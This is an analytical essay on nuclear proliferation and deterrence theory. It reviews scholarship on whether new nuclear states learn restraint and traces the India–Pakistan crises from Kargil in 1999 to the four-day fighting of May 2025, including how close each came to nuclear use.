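Waltz thought uncertainty would protect a nuclear-armed state, but it may endanger a state that is only close to having the weapons, because a rival that doubts whether its last strike worked has a reason to strike again. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability? (2026)*, a study of Iranian decisions between October 2023 and January 2025, fits this view. Iran's leaders concluded that showing off how close they were might invite an attack, and they tried to calm the region while quietly continuing weapons-related work. Israel and later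 the United States attacked anyway, and overall Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. Iran's losses in the same period could also explain this correlation. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally, and destroyed many Iranian air defenses, which gave Iran more reason to want a bomb and made it easier to attack.

Whether such attacks benefit the attacker depends heavily on what the target would have done otherwise. Suppose a nuclear-armed rival would do the attacker 10 units of harm a year for the next twenty years, an air campaign would do the attacker 15 units, and the campaign would delay the bomb by two years, the Pentagon's upper estimate for the 2025 attack. The delay prevents 20 units of harm if the target was certain to build a bomb and none if it never would have, so the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of a bomb was above 75 percent. But an attack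 might also make a hesitant government decide to build one. If it makes a bomb certain, the attacker suffers 180 units of harm over the remaining eighteen years plus the 15 from the campaign, and the attack is worthwhile only if the original chance was above 97.5 percent.

Other governments are also drawing conclusions from the war. Mann-Benn (2026), in the consultancy report *Deterrence Without the Bomb?*, thinks its apparent lesson is that only a nuclear weapon reliably deters attack. Defense Priorities' *Trump says his goal is to stop Iran getting a nuclear bomb* (2026) warns that the result might be many more nuclear weapons around the world. Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* expects several countries besides Iran to move closer to having them. North Korean officials have long said they learned this lesson from the fates of Saddam Hussein and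 Muammar Gaddafi.

So far these are mostly predictions by analysts, and no government has announced a weapons program because of the war. Doubts about American protection give South Korea, Germany and others a separate reason to consider one. The war could also discourage a state from starting a program. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in 2007 that states facing a nuclear-armed threat were less likely to pursue the bomb. *Proliferation & Instability*, an undergraduate thesis (Sagerstrom 2019), reports that they suspected fear of attack was the reason. But for a government already close to a bomb, Iran's experience looks like a reason to finish quickly and in secret.

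### What Horowitz found

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, Horowitz (2009) tested whether states' behavior changes with the length of time they have had nuclear weapons. He used several statistical models, supplemented by illustrative cases, to study whether challenges in militarized disputes were reciprocated, meaning that the target answered in kind.

Horowitz found that acquiring nuclear weapons made a state significantly more likely to respond militarily when challenged, and made its own challenges more likely to meet a military response. Both effects reversed over time. New nuclear states and their opponents seem to test each other, and neither backs down readily. Horowitz concluded that new nuclear states appear to be the riskiest.

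His explanation is trial and error. Leaders who have been through several disputes can better judge when their arsenals will make a difference, and their opponents get better at judging them. This learning is not quite the restraint that Waltz hoped for, because it may make a state better at coercion. An experienced state's challenges may meet less resistance because it makes fewer reckless threats, or because it has learned which opponents will give in. Either would lower the rate of reciprocation.

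Good Authority, a political science website, published a simpler comparison of how often countries had disputes in years with and without nuclear weapons, up to 2001. The rate was lower with nuclear weapons for China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain. It was higher for the Soviet Union and South Africa, though the Soviet years without the bomb were only 1945 to 1948. The United States had no years without the bomb to compare. After allowing for economic size and worldwide trends, the estimated effect of nuclear weapons was about half a dispute fewer per year. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

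Good Authority's results don't contradict Horowitz's, because an average over decades can hide a rise in disputes in the early years, the period that worries pessimists most. A hypothetical state might have two disputes a year before it gets the bomb, three a year for the next five years and one a year for the twenty after that. It would average 1.4 a year with the bomb, fewer than before, even though its first five years were its worst.

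### Learning by governments and learning by frightened leaders

Horowitz's measure of experience is time, which can't show what anyone learned. Two other scholars tried to explain how learning might happen.

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) argues that officials throughout a government gradually come to understand nuclear weapons, and that their understanding becomes part of agreements and routines, which he calls regimes. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. Later agreements covered accidents and dangerous encounters between warships. Such arrangements can outlast the people who negotiated them, and they bring the two sides into regular contact, so each learns more about the other.

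Nye found different degrees of learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, problems of control, proliferation, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of nuclear forces. The superpowers learned a good deal about avoiding accidents but little about stable arms competition or safer force structures. He also accepted that governments can learn the wrong lessons.

*Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen 2015) argues that leaders learn restraint from their own fear. In this account, leaders of new nuclear states who want to change the status quo make nuclear threats because they think these might work, and they stop only when a crisis makes them believe that nuclear war is hours or days away. In laboratory experiments, people who have been frightened take fewer risks afterward if they think they have some control over what frightened them. Cohen argues that the same thing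 happens to leaders, and that reading about past crises has no such effect.

In *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, Cohen also explains why leaders start out overconfident. According to NIICE's review of the book, the cause is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The Suez crisis of 1956 probably affected Nikita Khrushchev this way. He threatened Britain and France with missiles that could not yet do what he implied. They withdrew largely because of American financial pressure, but his son recalled him concluding that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect."

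According to Cohen, Khrushchev had missiles that could reliably reach the United States from 1959 onward. He issued ultimatums over Berlin and then put missiles in Cuba. After President Kennedy announced the blockade in October 1962, Khrushchev told his colleagues, "We started out and then got afraid." He never tried to put the missiles back. He also came to tolerate the Western presence in Berlin and made concessions in talks on a nuclear test ban.

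Mao Zedong went through something similar in 1969, five years after China's first test. Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on the disputed Zhenbao Island in March, and Mao came to fear that the Soviets would respond with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders left Beijing and city residents dug tunnels. When a plane carrying Soviet negotiators approached in October, China put its missile forces on their highest alert, and Mao's deputy, Lin Biao, demanded reports every few minutes. Cohen notes that China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since. Cohen's third case is Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's military ruler, in the 2002 crisis with India.

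There are only three cases, and in all of them the leader got through the crisis. If frightened leaders sometimes lash out, such a case might have ended in nuclear war, and nobody would cite it as an example of learning. Cohen says that fear does not explain how the United States, Britain and France behaved in their early years with nuclear weapons. China also fits his argument less well than he suggests. In February 1979 it invaded Vietnam, which had signed a treaty with Moscow three months earlier. Mao was dead by then, but Cohen expects successors who lived through the same crisis to share the caution.

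Even if Cohen is right, learning restraint through crises is dangerous. If every new nuclear state needs one such crisis, and each crisis carries a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, then with ten new nuclear states the chance of at least one nuclear war is about 40 percent.

Cohen's condition about control links this danger to the danger of preventive attack. He warned in 2015 that the United States should not threaten a nuclear-armed Iran with invasion. He thought leaders who believe their regime is doomed anyway have no reason to become cautious and are most likely to use their weapons. If Iran builds a bomb now, after two bombing campaigns, by his reasoning its leaders will be less likely to believe that moderation would protect them.

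### Bell and Miller's case against nuclear learning

Bell and Miller (2022), in *The Limits of Nuclear Learning in the New Nuclear Age*, argue that nuclear learning is rare and often goes in the wrong direction. They say learning is difficult partly because the agencies that run nuclear weapons are secretive and tend to resist outside evaluation. Nuclear weapons also stay in the background of most crises, so officials can rarely tell what difference the weapons made. Scholars still dispute, for example, whether the atomic bombs caused Japan to surrender in 1945.

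States may also have little incentive to learn. Waltz thought the threat of failure makes states copy successful ones, but he also believed that nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest. If he was right about that protection, a nuclear state can make serious mistakes and survive. This argument leaves out the fear of nuclear war, which gives leaders a strong reason to be careful even when nobody can conquer their states.

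A state that does learn may become more aggressive. Bell and Miller suggest that North Korea could reasonably have concluded that its weapons won diplomatic concessions, and that the United States could reasonably have concluded that an arms race helped it win the Cold War. Restraint doesn't necessarily spread, because a rival may take advantage of it. Experienced nuclear states also have trouble teaching new ones. Pakistan distrusted American coded locks for nuclear weapons, and the United States read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as forbidding it to share them.

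Leaders can also mistake luck for skill. If a crisis ends well, they can conclude that careful management works, and the outcome gives them no reason to doubt it. Kennedy's advisers did not know in 1962 that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an American invasion. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, learned this three decades later, and it changed his view of how well they had controlled events. Bell and Miller cite the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who concluded that governments learned little about the limits of their control even from this crisis.

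They then test the learning hypothesis on the United States and the Soviet Union. If the superpowers had learned that nuclear weapons are good only for deterrence, they should have stopped using them to apply pressure. But President Nixon considered using them in Vietnam several times. He put nuclear forces on alert to send a signal in October 1969, and American forces went on alert again during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. The Carter administration reportedly considered using short-range nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Iran. Neither superpower fully accepted mutual vulnerability. Both kept plans for first use and over time developed more limited options that would have been easier to use.

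The record on accidents is better. The United States had nineteen accidents involving nuclear weapons in the 1950s, twelve in the 1960s and only one between 1970 and 1980. The number fell partly because it stopped keeping armed bombers in the air after the 1968 crash at Thule. That decision looks like learning, although missiles were taking over much of the bombers' role anyway.

But false alarms continued. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a warning computer, and officers thought a large Soviet attack was under way. Carter's national security adviser was minutes from waking him when the officers found the mistake. Faulty computer chips caused more false alarms the next year. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer ignored his instructions to pass the warning on. A few months later, a NATO exercise called Able Archer led Soviet officials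 to seriously consider whether a first strike was coming.

All this is strong evidence against the idea that experience makes nuclear states safe in every respect, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they learn to avoid direct confrontations. The superpowers kept building weapons for fighting a nuclear war, but after 1962 neither did anything like the Berlin ultimatums or the deployment to Cuba. Bell and Miller, like Trachtenberg, attribute this restraint to the political settlement in Europe. But the settlement took shape around the time of the Cuban crisis, and fear may have helped to produce it.

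Nixon's alerts may support Cohen. Nixon was out of office in October 1962, so he had not faced the decisions that frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. If caution depends on having made such decisions, it should disappear as leaders retire. Almost nobody now in power has been through a comparable crisis. Nye's agreements were supposed to preserve the lesson, but they can lapse. US-Russian cooperation on nuclear security broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and New START has since expired.

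### Other reasons a nuclear state might calm down

States often build nuclear weapons when a rivalry is at its worst, so their disputes would probably become less frequent afterward even if they learned nothing. France tested its first bomb in 1960, during the Algerian war, which ended two years later because France accepted Algerian independence. In a statistical model that counts years since the first test, France would still look like a new nuclear state becoming more peaceful.

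A change of rivals matters too. Sagerstrom notes that within ten years of becoming a nuclear state, China had steadier relations with the United States than it had had in decades. The two governments now had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. Rivals may also move their conflicts elsewhere. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* finds that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. After 1962 the superpowers were cautious about fighting each other but showed little general restraint, arming opposite sides in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan.

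Arsenals also tend to become larger and harder to destroy over time, which could make a state less nervous. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which each side has less incentive to strike first if the other could strike back. When that incentive is strong, conventional war is much less likely, because it could so easily turn nuclear. By this reasoning, however, conventional fighting should become more likely as a new arsenal matures. If the states Horowitz studied calmed down anyway, something else must have outweighed this effect.

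Changes of leader could explain some of the pattern, since Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, partly because of his recklessness. But he had already changed course while still in charge, facing the same American president with much the same arsenal. This makes his case the best single piece of evidence for learning. Failure in Cuba alone does not easily explain the change, because his ultimatums over Berlin had also failed without making him cautious. Cohen says that he felt no fear of imminent nuclear war over Berlin. However, it is hard to establish independently whether a leader was afraid, since historians could easily infer fear from his later caution.

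India and Pakistan offer a better test in one respect, because they have remained enemies and disputed the same territory since they acquired nuclear weapons. Cohen thinks Pakistan became more cautious after 2002, while Bell and Miller think both countries have grown more willing to take risks.

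## What did the India–Pakistan crises from 1999 to 2019 show?

India and Pakistan come closer than any other pair to the case that optimists and pessimists argue about. They tested nuclear weapons within three weeks of each other in May 1998. They share a long border, both have claimed Kashmir since 1947, and armed groups based in Pakistan attack Indian targets. The Cold War superpowers were far apart and had no such quarrel over land. Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, adds in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that the superpowers also did not have to deal with chronic terrorism between them.

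Kashmir's ruler acceded to India in 1947. Pakistan considers the accession illegal and points out that India never held the vote it promised the Kashmiris. A ceasefire line, the Line of Control, divides the territory. India would accept it as a permanent border, but Pakistan wants more of Kashmir and has the weaker army.

### The stability–instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability–instability paradox in 1965. If both sides think a conventional war is very unlikely to turn nuclear, their nuclear weapons do little to deter one. The Soviet army looked stronger than NATO's forces, so NATO worried that the Soviet Union might seize West Germany, believing that the United States would not risk its own cities to save it. The United States therefore tried to make escalation more likely by stationing troops and short-range nuclear weapons where a Soviet attack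 would run into them.

Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argued that most scholars had it backward when they used the same idea to explain the violence in South Asia, because there the dissatisfied state is the weaker one. He estimated that Pakistan could match India near the border for the first few weeks of a war. After about six weeks India would have 28 divisions to Pakistan's 21, and over several months it would win. If nuclear escalation were unlikely, India could answer any provocation with an invasion, and Pakistan would be foolish to provoke it.

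Suppose India values crushing Pakistan's army at 20 and a nuclear war at −1,000. India then gains by invading only if the chance of nuclear war is below 2 percent. It would invade at 0.1 percent but stay out at 10 percent, which would let Pakistan send a few battalions across the Line of Control. Pakistan also needs the chance to be tiny while the fighting stays small, or it would not dare to start. On Kapur's account, Pakistan therefore benefits when small clashes look safe and a big war looks very dangerous. The danger of a big war also attracts foreign governments, which might press India to negotiate over Kashmir.

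### Two doctrines

India has had its no-first-use policy since 2003. Under it, India promises massive retaliation and, as Sood explains, does not distinguish battlefield nuclear weapons from larger ones.

Pakistan refuses to pledge not to use nuclear weapons first because it wants them to deter a conventional invasion. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear program, told visiting Italian physicists when Pakistan might use them. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) lists his four conditions: India takes a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroys a large part of its army or air force, strangles its economy, or destabilizes it from within. Yusuf, a former Pakistani national security adviser, and Zeb find these conditions reassuring because they are extreme. But Kidwai did not say how much territory Pakistan would have to lose. Pakistan later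 adopted what it calls full spectrum deterrence and built the short-range Nasr missile to threaten nuclear use much earlier in a conflict.

Both threats are hard to believe, so each government has some reason to think the other is bluffing. Pakistan would risk its own destruction by using a nuclear weapon on Indian tanks. India would have to respond to one small explosion, perhaps on Pakistani soil, with an attack that would bring retaliation against its own cities.

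### Five crises

| Crisis | Trigger | Force used | Farthest reach | Nuclear signals | Mediation | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops seize peaks in Indian Kashmir | Infantry, artillery, Indian air strikes | Pakistan 8–12 km across the Line; India stays on its own side | A Pakistani official's remark; disputed reports of preparations | United States, against Pakistan | Pakistan withdraws |
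| 2001–02 | Attacks on India's parliament and an army camp | Mass mobilization, shelling | No invasion | Pakistani missile tests; warnings from both sides | United States, helped by Britain | Pakistan promises to stop infiltration; India demobilizes |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Gunmen attack the city | None | Indian jets briefly enter Pakistani airspace, by mistake according to India | None | United States, helped by China | Pakistan arrests militant leaders |
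| Uri, 2016 | Gunmen attack an army camp | Night raids by Indian special forces | Pakistani side of the Line | None | Very little | India says it has finished; Pakistan denies the raids |
| Balakot, 2019 | Suicide bombing in Kashmir | Air strikes by both sides, an air battle | Undisputed Pakistani territory | Pakistan publicizes a meeting of its nuclear command; each side accuses the other of preparations | United States and others | Pakistan returns a captured pilot |

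Kargil began a few months after prime ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan had met in Lahore to improve relations. Pakistani soldiers, whom their government passed off as Kashmiri militants, occupied heights above the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. India sent infantry uphill against them and began air strikes on May 26, with orders that its pilots not cross the Line of Control. It lost two planes and a helicopter within days. On May 30 Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal." A spokesman soon said he had not meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, then on the White House staff, later wrote that American intelligence had detected Pakistani preparations to deploy them. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief behind the operation, denied moving any. By early July India was winning. Sharif flew to Washington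 for help, and President Clinton told him to withdraw.

The next crisis lasted ten months. After gunmen attacked India's parliament on December 13, 2001, India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and sent at least 500,000 troops to the border. Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, banned both groups in January. The most dangerous weeks followed an attack in May at Kaluchak, where gunmen killed more than thirty people, mostly soldiers' families. India's forces were in position to invade, and Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days. In early June, an American envoy, Richard Armitage, got Musharraf to promise a permanent end to infiltration across the Line, and announced the promise in India. Vajpayee later called the crisis "a touch-and-go affair" in an interview reported by The Irish Times (*Vajpayee says India was on brink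 of war*). India never attacked, but according to Sood, its mobilization cost about $1.5 billion and caused 798 casualties.

On November 26, 2008, ten Lashkar gunmen landed in Mumbai by boat and began a three-day attack in which 174 people died. India did not mobilize its army. Two days into the attack, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with an imminent attack. Yusuf and Zeb report that the caller was an al-Qaeda prisoner in a Pakistani jail. Pakistan's armed forces stepped up their preparations, and it took hours for the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, to confirm that the call was a hoax. Pakistan had also chosen Indian military sites to hit immediately with conventional weapons if India struck, so even a limited Indian raid might have escalated quickly.

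On September 18, 2016, militants killed nineteen Indian soldiers at Uri. Ten days later, five Indian teams crossed the Line of Control at night, attacked what India called militant launch pads, and returned before dawn. Both armies had made small raids before, but this time Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government announced the raid. Pakistan denied that it had happened and blamed artillery fire for the deaths of two of its soldiers, so it had no raid to retaliate for.

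That way out was not available in 2019. On February 14 a suicide bomber killed at least forty Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India said was a Jaish training camp at Balakot, outside Kashmir. *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan 2022) describes this as the first time a nuclear-armed state had used air power against the undisputed territory of another. Pakistani aircraft struck back the next morning and shot down an Indian fighter, and Pakistan captured the pilot.

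Officials on both sides then raised the nuclear danger with Washington. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, recalled Indian officials telling him that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan's army chief told John Bolton, the national security adviser, that India had moved its weapons first. Pompeo wrote that it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects that Pompeo exaggerated somewhat. But India reportedly sent a nuclear submarine to sea to deter Pakistan, according to South Asian Voices, a website of the Stimson Center in Washington. Pakistan returned the pilot on March 1.

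### Did nuclear weapons keep the wars small or help to start them?

In the 2008 article *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, the political scientist Sumit Ganguly argues that fear of nuclear escalation kept these conflicts small. He supports this by comparing Kargil with the war of 1965. In 1965 Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir, and India invaded Pakistani Punjab within a week of the war's outbreak, although its prime minister was untried and its army was still recovering from its defeat by China. In 1999 India had a more confident government, a much stronger army and two strike corps ready in Punjab, but it kept the war to the Kargil area.

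He acknowledges that this is an inference, since Indian leaders did not say so publicly at the time. The comparison is good evidence, but India also had less need to widen the war in 1999. Its infantry was retaking the peaks, and its restraint helped turn even China against Pakistan's operation. If the assaults had kept failing, Vajpayee would have faced a harder choice.

Kapur agrees that fear of a nuclear response helped to restrain India, but he disagrees about Pakistan. Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's former prime minister, told him that nuclear deterrence may have led Pakistani leaders to conclude in 1989 that a low-level uprising could draw attention to Kashmir without bringing an Indian invasion. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said that Pakistan had felt less threatened since the 1998 tests, and that at Kargil there were "limits as to what India could do in response."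 Kapur calls his view "strategic pessimism," according to New Paradigms Forum's *South Asian Stability & Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. It holds that Pakistani leaders could start a war even if they calculated sensibly, whereas Sagan's pessimism depends on accidents or badly run armies.

Ganguly replies that other things changed at the same time. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan freed Pakistan's resources for Kashmir, where India's own misrule had provoked a revolt. This explains the insurgency well, but Kargil less well. By 1999 the Afghan war against the Soviets was long over and India had largely contained the revolt, yet Pakistan sent in its regular army. But Pakistan had also fought for Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before it had nuclear weapons. Most likely, the generals already wanted Kashmir, and nuclear weapons made them think they could pursue it without facing an invasion.

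The crisis of 2001–02 fits Ganguly's argument better than Kapur's. Ganguly points out that India's lack of equipment for quick raids on militant camps can't explain why it did not start a larger war in May 2002, when its army was in place. Vajpayee's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later said he had been fairly sure that Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if India crossed the border. He doubted that Pakistan would carry out the threat, but expected an all-out war in any case. Kapur adds that India had lost the advantage of surprise and did not want to anger the United States, which needed Pakistan for its war in Afghanistan. Nuclear weapons were therefore one of several restraints. No public evidence proves that Pakistan's generals ordered the attack on India's parliament that started the crisis, and Ganguly doubts that they could control every group they had armed.

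Indian officials disagreed about why India did not strike Pakistan after the Mumbai attacks. Some told Sood that Pakistan's threat of first use had deterred a strike. Others said India could not hit Lashkar's leaders without killing civilians. India considered intercepted calls to be proof that Pakistan's military intelligence service was involved in the attacks, which Pakistan denied. If India was right, the planners may well have been counting on India's restraint, as Kapur would expect.

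Both men wrote these articles before the strikes of 2016 and 2019. Ganguly's main claim held up, because neither crisis became a full-scale war. But he had partly based his case for strong deterrence on the fact that Indian pilots would not cross the Line in 1999, and in 2019 they bombed Pakistan proper. Kapur had warned that repeated provocation would wear out India's patience, and it did. He was too hopeful on another point. In 2005 he noted that Indian leaders increasingly believed they could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, and that this had coincided with calmer Pakistani behavior. A decade later that belief was leading India to use force.

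By 2019 Snyder's original paradox described India rather well. India, the stronger state, was using limited force because it doubted that Pakistan would respond with nuclear weapons. Pakistan was still relying on the fear that a larger war would turn nuclear. Both beliefs can be correct, but only if the two governments roughly agree on when a war stops being limited.

### What the leaders learned

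India and Pakistan learned some of the lessons that optimists hope for. Pakistan lost hundreds of soldiers at Kargil and ended up isolated, and it has not tried to seize Indian-held territory since. The 2002 scare led to a ceasefire in 2003, several years of serious peace talks and, in 2005, an agreement to give notice of ballistic missile tests. Even while their armies faced each other across the border, the two governments still exchanged lists of their nuclear sites on January 1, 2002, as an old agreement required.

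Both countries also learned to take risks. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistani leaders concluded from the 2002 crisis that occasional reminders of their nuclear weapons influenced India and Washington. Indian officers concluded that their mobilization had been too slow. They discussed Cold Start, a plan for quick, shallow attacks that would end before Pakistan had reason to use nuclear weapons. India's government denied adopting the plan, but the discussion gave Pakistan a justification for the Nasr missile. General V. P. Malik, India's army chief during Kargil, told Kapur that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, India could do something similar.

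Pakistan's denial in 2016 kept the peace that week, but it also encouraged some Indian officials to think they could strike again without reprisal. After Balakot, both sides claimed to have won: Modi's supporters said he had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff, while Kidwai said Pakistan's response had restored deterrence. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) warned that if Pakistan mistook real Indian threats for bluster, leaders could publicly commit themselves to steps that would be hard to reverse. Dalton (2020), in *How Different Is the “New Normal” from the Old Normal in South Asian Crises?*, thought the new pattern might closely resemble the old one. It did in that both sides stopped within days, but each Indian use of force went further than the one before, including in May 2025.

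### American mediation and luck

The Arms Control Association's *The Pulwama Crisis* says that outsiders, chiefly the United States, were essential to ending every crisis before 2019 peacefully. That seems too strong for 2016, when the main reason for the peaceful ending was Pakistan's denial that India had carried out a cross-border raid. Ganguly gives Washington less credit and notes that the fighting at Kargil continued after the United States stepped in. But Sharif called for a withdrawal eight days after he saw Clinton, which suggests that American pressure worked slowly.

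The Arms Control Association adds that both governments see mediation as insurance against all-out escalation. That belief can encourage them to take risks. Pakistan's planners launched Kargil partly because they expected other countries to intervene in their favor, and India massed its army in 2002 partly so that Washington would press Pakistan. Waltz's theory does not account for this kind of restraint, which depends on a third country that both sides will listen to and that has its own reasons to act. In 2002 and 2008 the United States needed Pakistan's supply routes and its troops on the Afghan border. The United States no longer has that interest, and a future pair of nuclear rivals may have no such mediator.

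Narang and Sagan think that recent crises among the newer nuclear states stayed limited "largely through luck." This gives too little credit to some deliberate choices, such as India's orders to its pilots in 1999 and Pakistan's return of the captured airman. But the airman was lucky to survive being shot down. Pakistan said the bombs at Balakot had fallen on a hillside, and a direct hit on a full building would have made it much harder for Pakistan to respond mildly. During the air battle the next day, Indian air defenses shot down an Indian helicopter, killing everyone aboard.

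Five crises are also too few to show that the risk was low. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 59 percent chance that all five ended without it. At 20 percent each, that chance would have been about one in three.

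## What did the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan show?

For four days in May 2025, India and Pakistan fired missiles and hundreds of drones at each other. Fewer than 200 people died, well short of the 1,000 battle deaths that some studies use to define a war. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) calls it the two countries' most severe military confrontation since their 1971 war. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) compares it with the Kargil war instead. Kargil killed more people, but India confined that war to one stretch of mountains, whereas in 2025 its missiles hit air bases across Pakistan.

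### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On April 22, gunmen killed 26 civilians, mostly tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the gunmen singled out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack a false-flag operation and offered a joint investigation. India refused, and former Indian officials told McClafferty that cooperation after the Mumbai attacks had achieved nothing. Christopher Clary notes in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) that India released little evidence against Pakistan, but that most foreign governments believed the charge because of Pakistan's history of supporting militants.

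India first responded by suspending the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share and had stayed in force through every earlier crisis. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war.

Shortly after midnight on May 7, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four were in Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland. The Punjab sites included centers linked to Lashkar-e-Taiba at Muridke and to Jaish-e-Mohammed at Bahawalpur. India hit the nearer targets with artillery and drones, while its aircraft fired cruise missiles and glide bombs at the more distant ones from inside Indian airspace. India then used the hotline between the two armies' operations chiefs to tell Pakistan that it had avoided military targets and would stop unless Pakistan escalated.

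Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft that night. In *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, Ladwig (2026) thinks India's restraint contributed to these losses. Air forces normally attack the enemy's radars and anti-aircraft missiles first, but India did not, probably to show that its aims were limited. An Indian defense attaché later blamed political restrictions for the losses, though senior commanders denied that politicians had interfered.

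The fighting could have ended there. As Sood points out, India could have said it had punished the terrorists, and Pakistan could have said it had punished India for attacking. But Pakistan's leaders apparently did not think this was enough to deter another attack.

Over the next two nights Pakistan sent waves of drones into India. Ladwig cites an estimate of more than 300 on the first night and about 600 on the second. Many were cheap decoys, meant partly to make Indian radars switch on and reveal their positions. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, an analysis by the American research group NBR, counts 15 Indian locations attacked in the first wave and 36 in the next. India responded with drones that home in on radar signals, and said it was acting "in the same domain, with the same intensity." But Pakistan publicly denied sending any drones, so many Pakistanis saw the Indian response,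 which reached Lahore and Karachi, as a new and unprovoked attack.

The heaviest exchange came on the night of May 9–10. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, and India attacked at least eleven military sites, most of them air bases. It is still unclear who escalated first. At about 2:30 a.m., explosions at Nur Khan air base, near Rawalpindi, woke people in Islamabad. Indian missiles cratered runways at Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan and hit hangars at three other bases. One imagery analyst whom Clary cites concluded that the bases had suffered some damage but could still operate.

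Ladwig dates some of the most damaging strikes, including those on Sargodha's runways, to a second wave at about 10 a.m. Indian officials told parliament that Pakistan's operations chief first tried to phone his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m. If both accounts are right, India struck again after Pakistan had tried to call. The two officers spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30 p.m.

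Meanwhile, the armies fired artillery and mortars at each other along the Line of Control, killing more than 50 people, perhaps most of the deaths in the conflict. The table compares the governments' claims with outside evidence, largely as Clary assessed it.

| Disputed point | India | Pakistan | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the May 7 strikes | More than 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Pakistan had time to clear likely targets, so a high militant toll is doubtful |
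| Indian aircraft lost | Some losses, number not disclosed; no pilots killed | Six | At least two, perhaps four |
| Drone raids before the last night | Hundreds of Pakistani drones | None | Indian air defenses were clearly firing at something on both nights |
| Damage to Indian bases | Limited, at four bases | Major | Almost none visible in satellite images |
| Who arranged the ceasefire | The two armies, directly | The United States | American officials carried messages; the armies settled it by phone |

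### How close the fighting came to nuclear weapons

Both governments said less about nuclear weapons than in many earlier crises. The Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar wrote in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* that neither government had signaled a higher nuclear alert. She also noted that both had kept their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

The main exception came on the last morning. At 7:30 a.m. in Pakistan, Reuters, citing the military, reported that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the country's nuclear command. Three hours later the defense minister said no meeting had been scheduled. Around that time, army chief Asim Munir was on the phone with US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Pakistan may have made the announcement to get Washington's attention, but the order of events is too uncertain to tell.

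On May 8 Vice President JD Vance said that the war was "fundamentally none of our business." The next day, around noon in Washington, he phoned Prime Minister Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. CNN reported that the administration had received "alarming intelligence" that morning. Sood says the Americans had picked up signs of more strikes and reports that Pakistan was planning a command authority meeting. The call came before the strikes on the air bases and about ten hours before the public announcement of the meeting, so neither can have prompted it.

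Clary suggests that American intelligence may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. Such a change would fit Pakistan's system of conditional control, under which crews assemble the weapons early in a crisis. Nobody has published evidence that this happened. If it did, the lack of public threats was a poor guide to activity at the bases. President Trump later said that without American efforts the conflict "would have been a nuclear war." *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) accepts that his claim about the danger had some merit, but the public evidence does not show that nuclear use was close.

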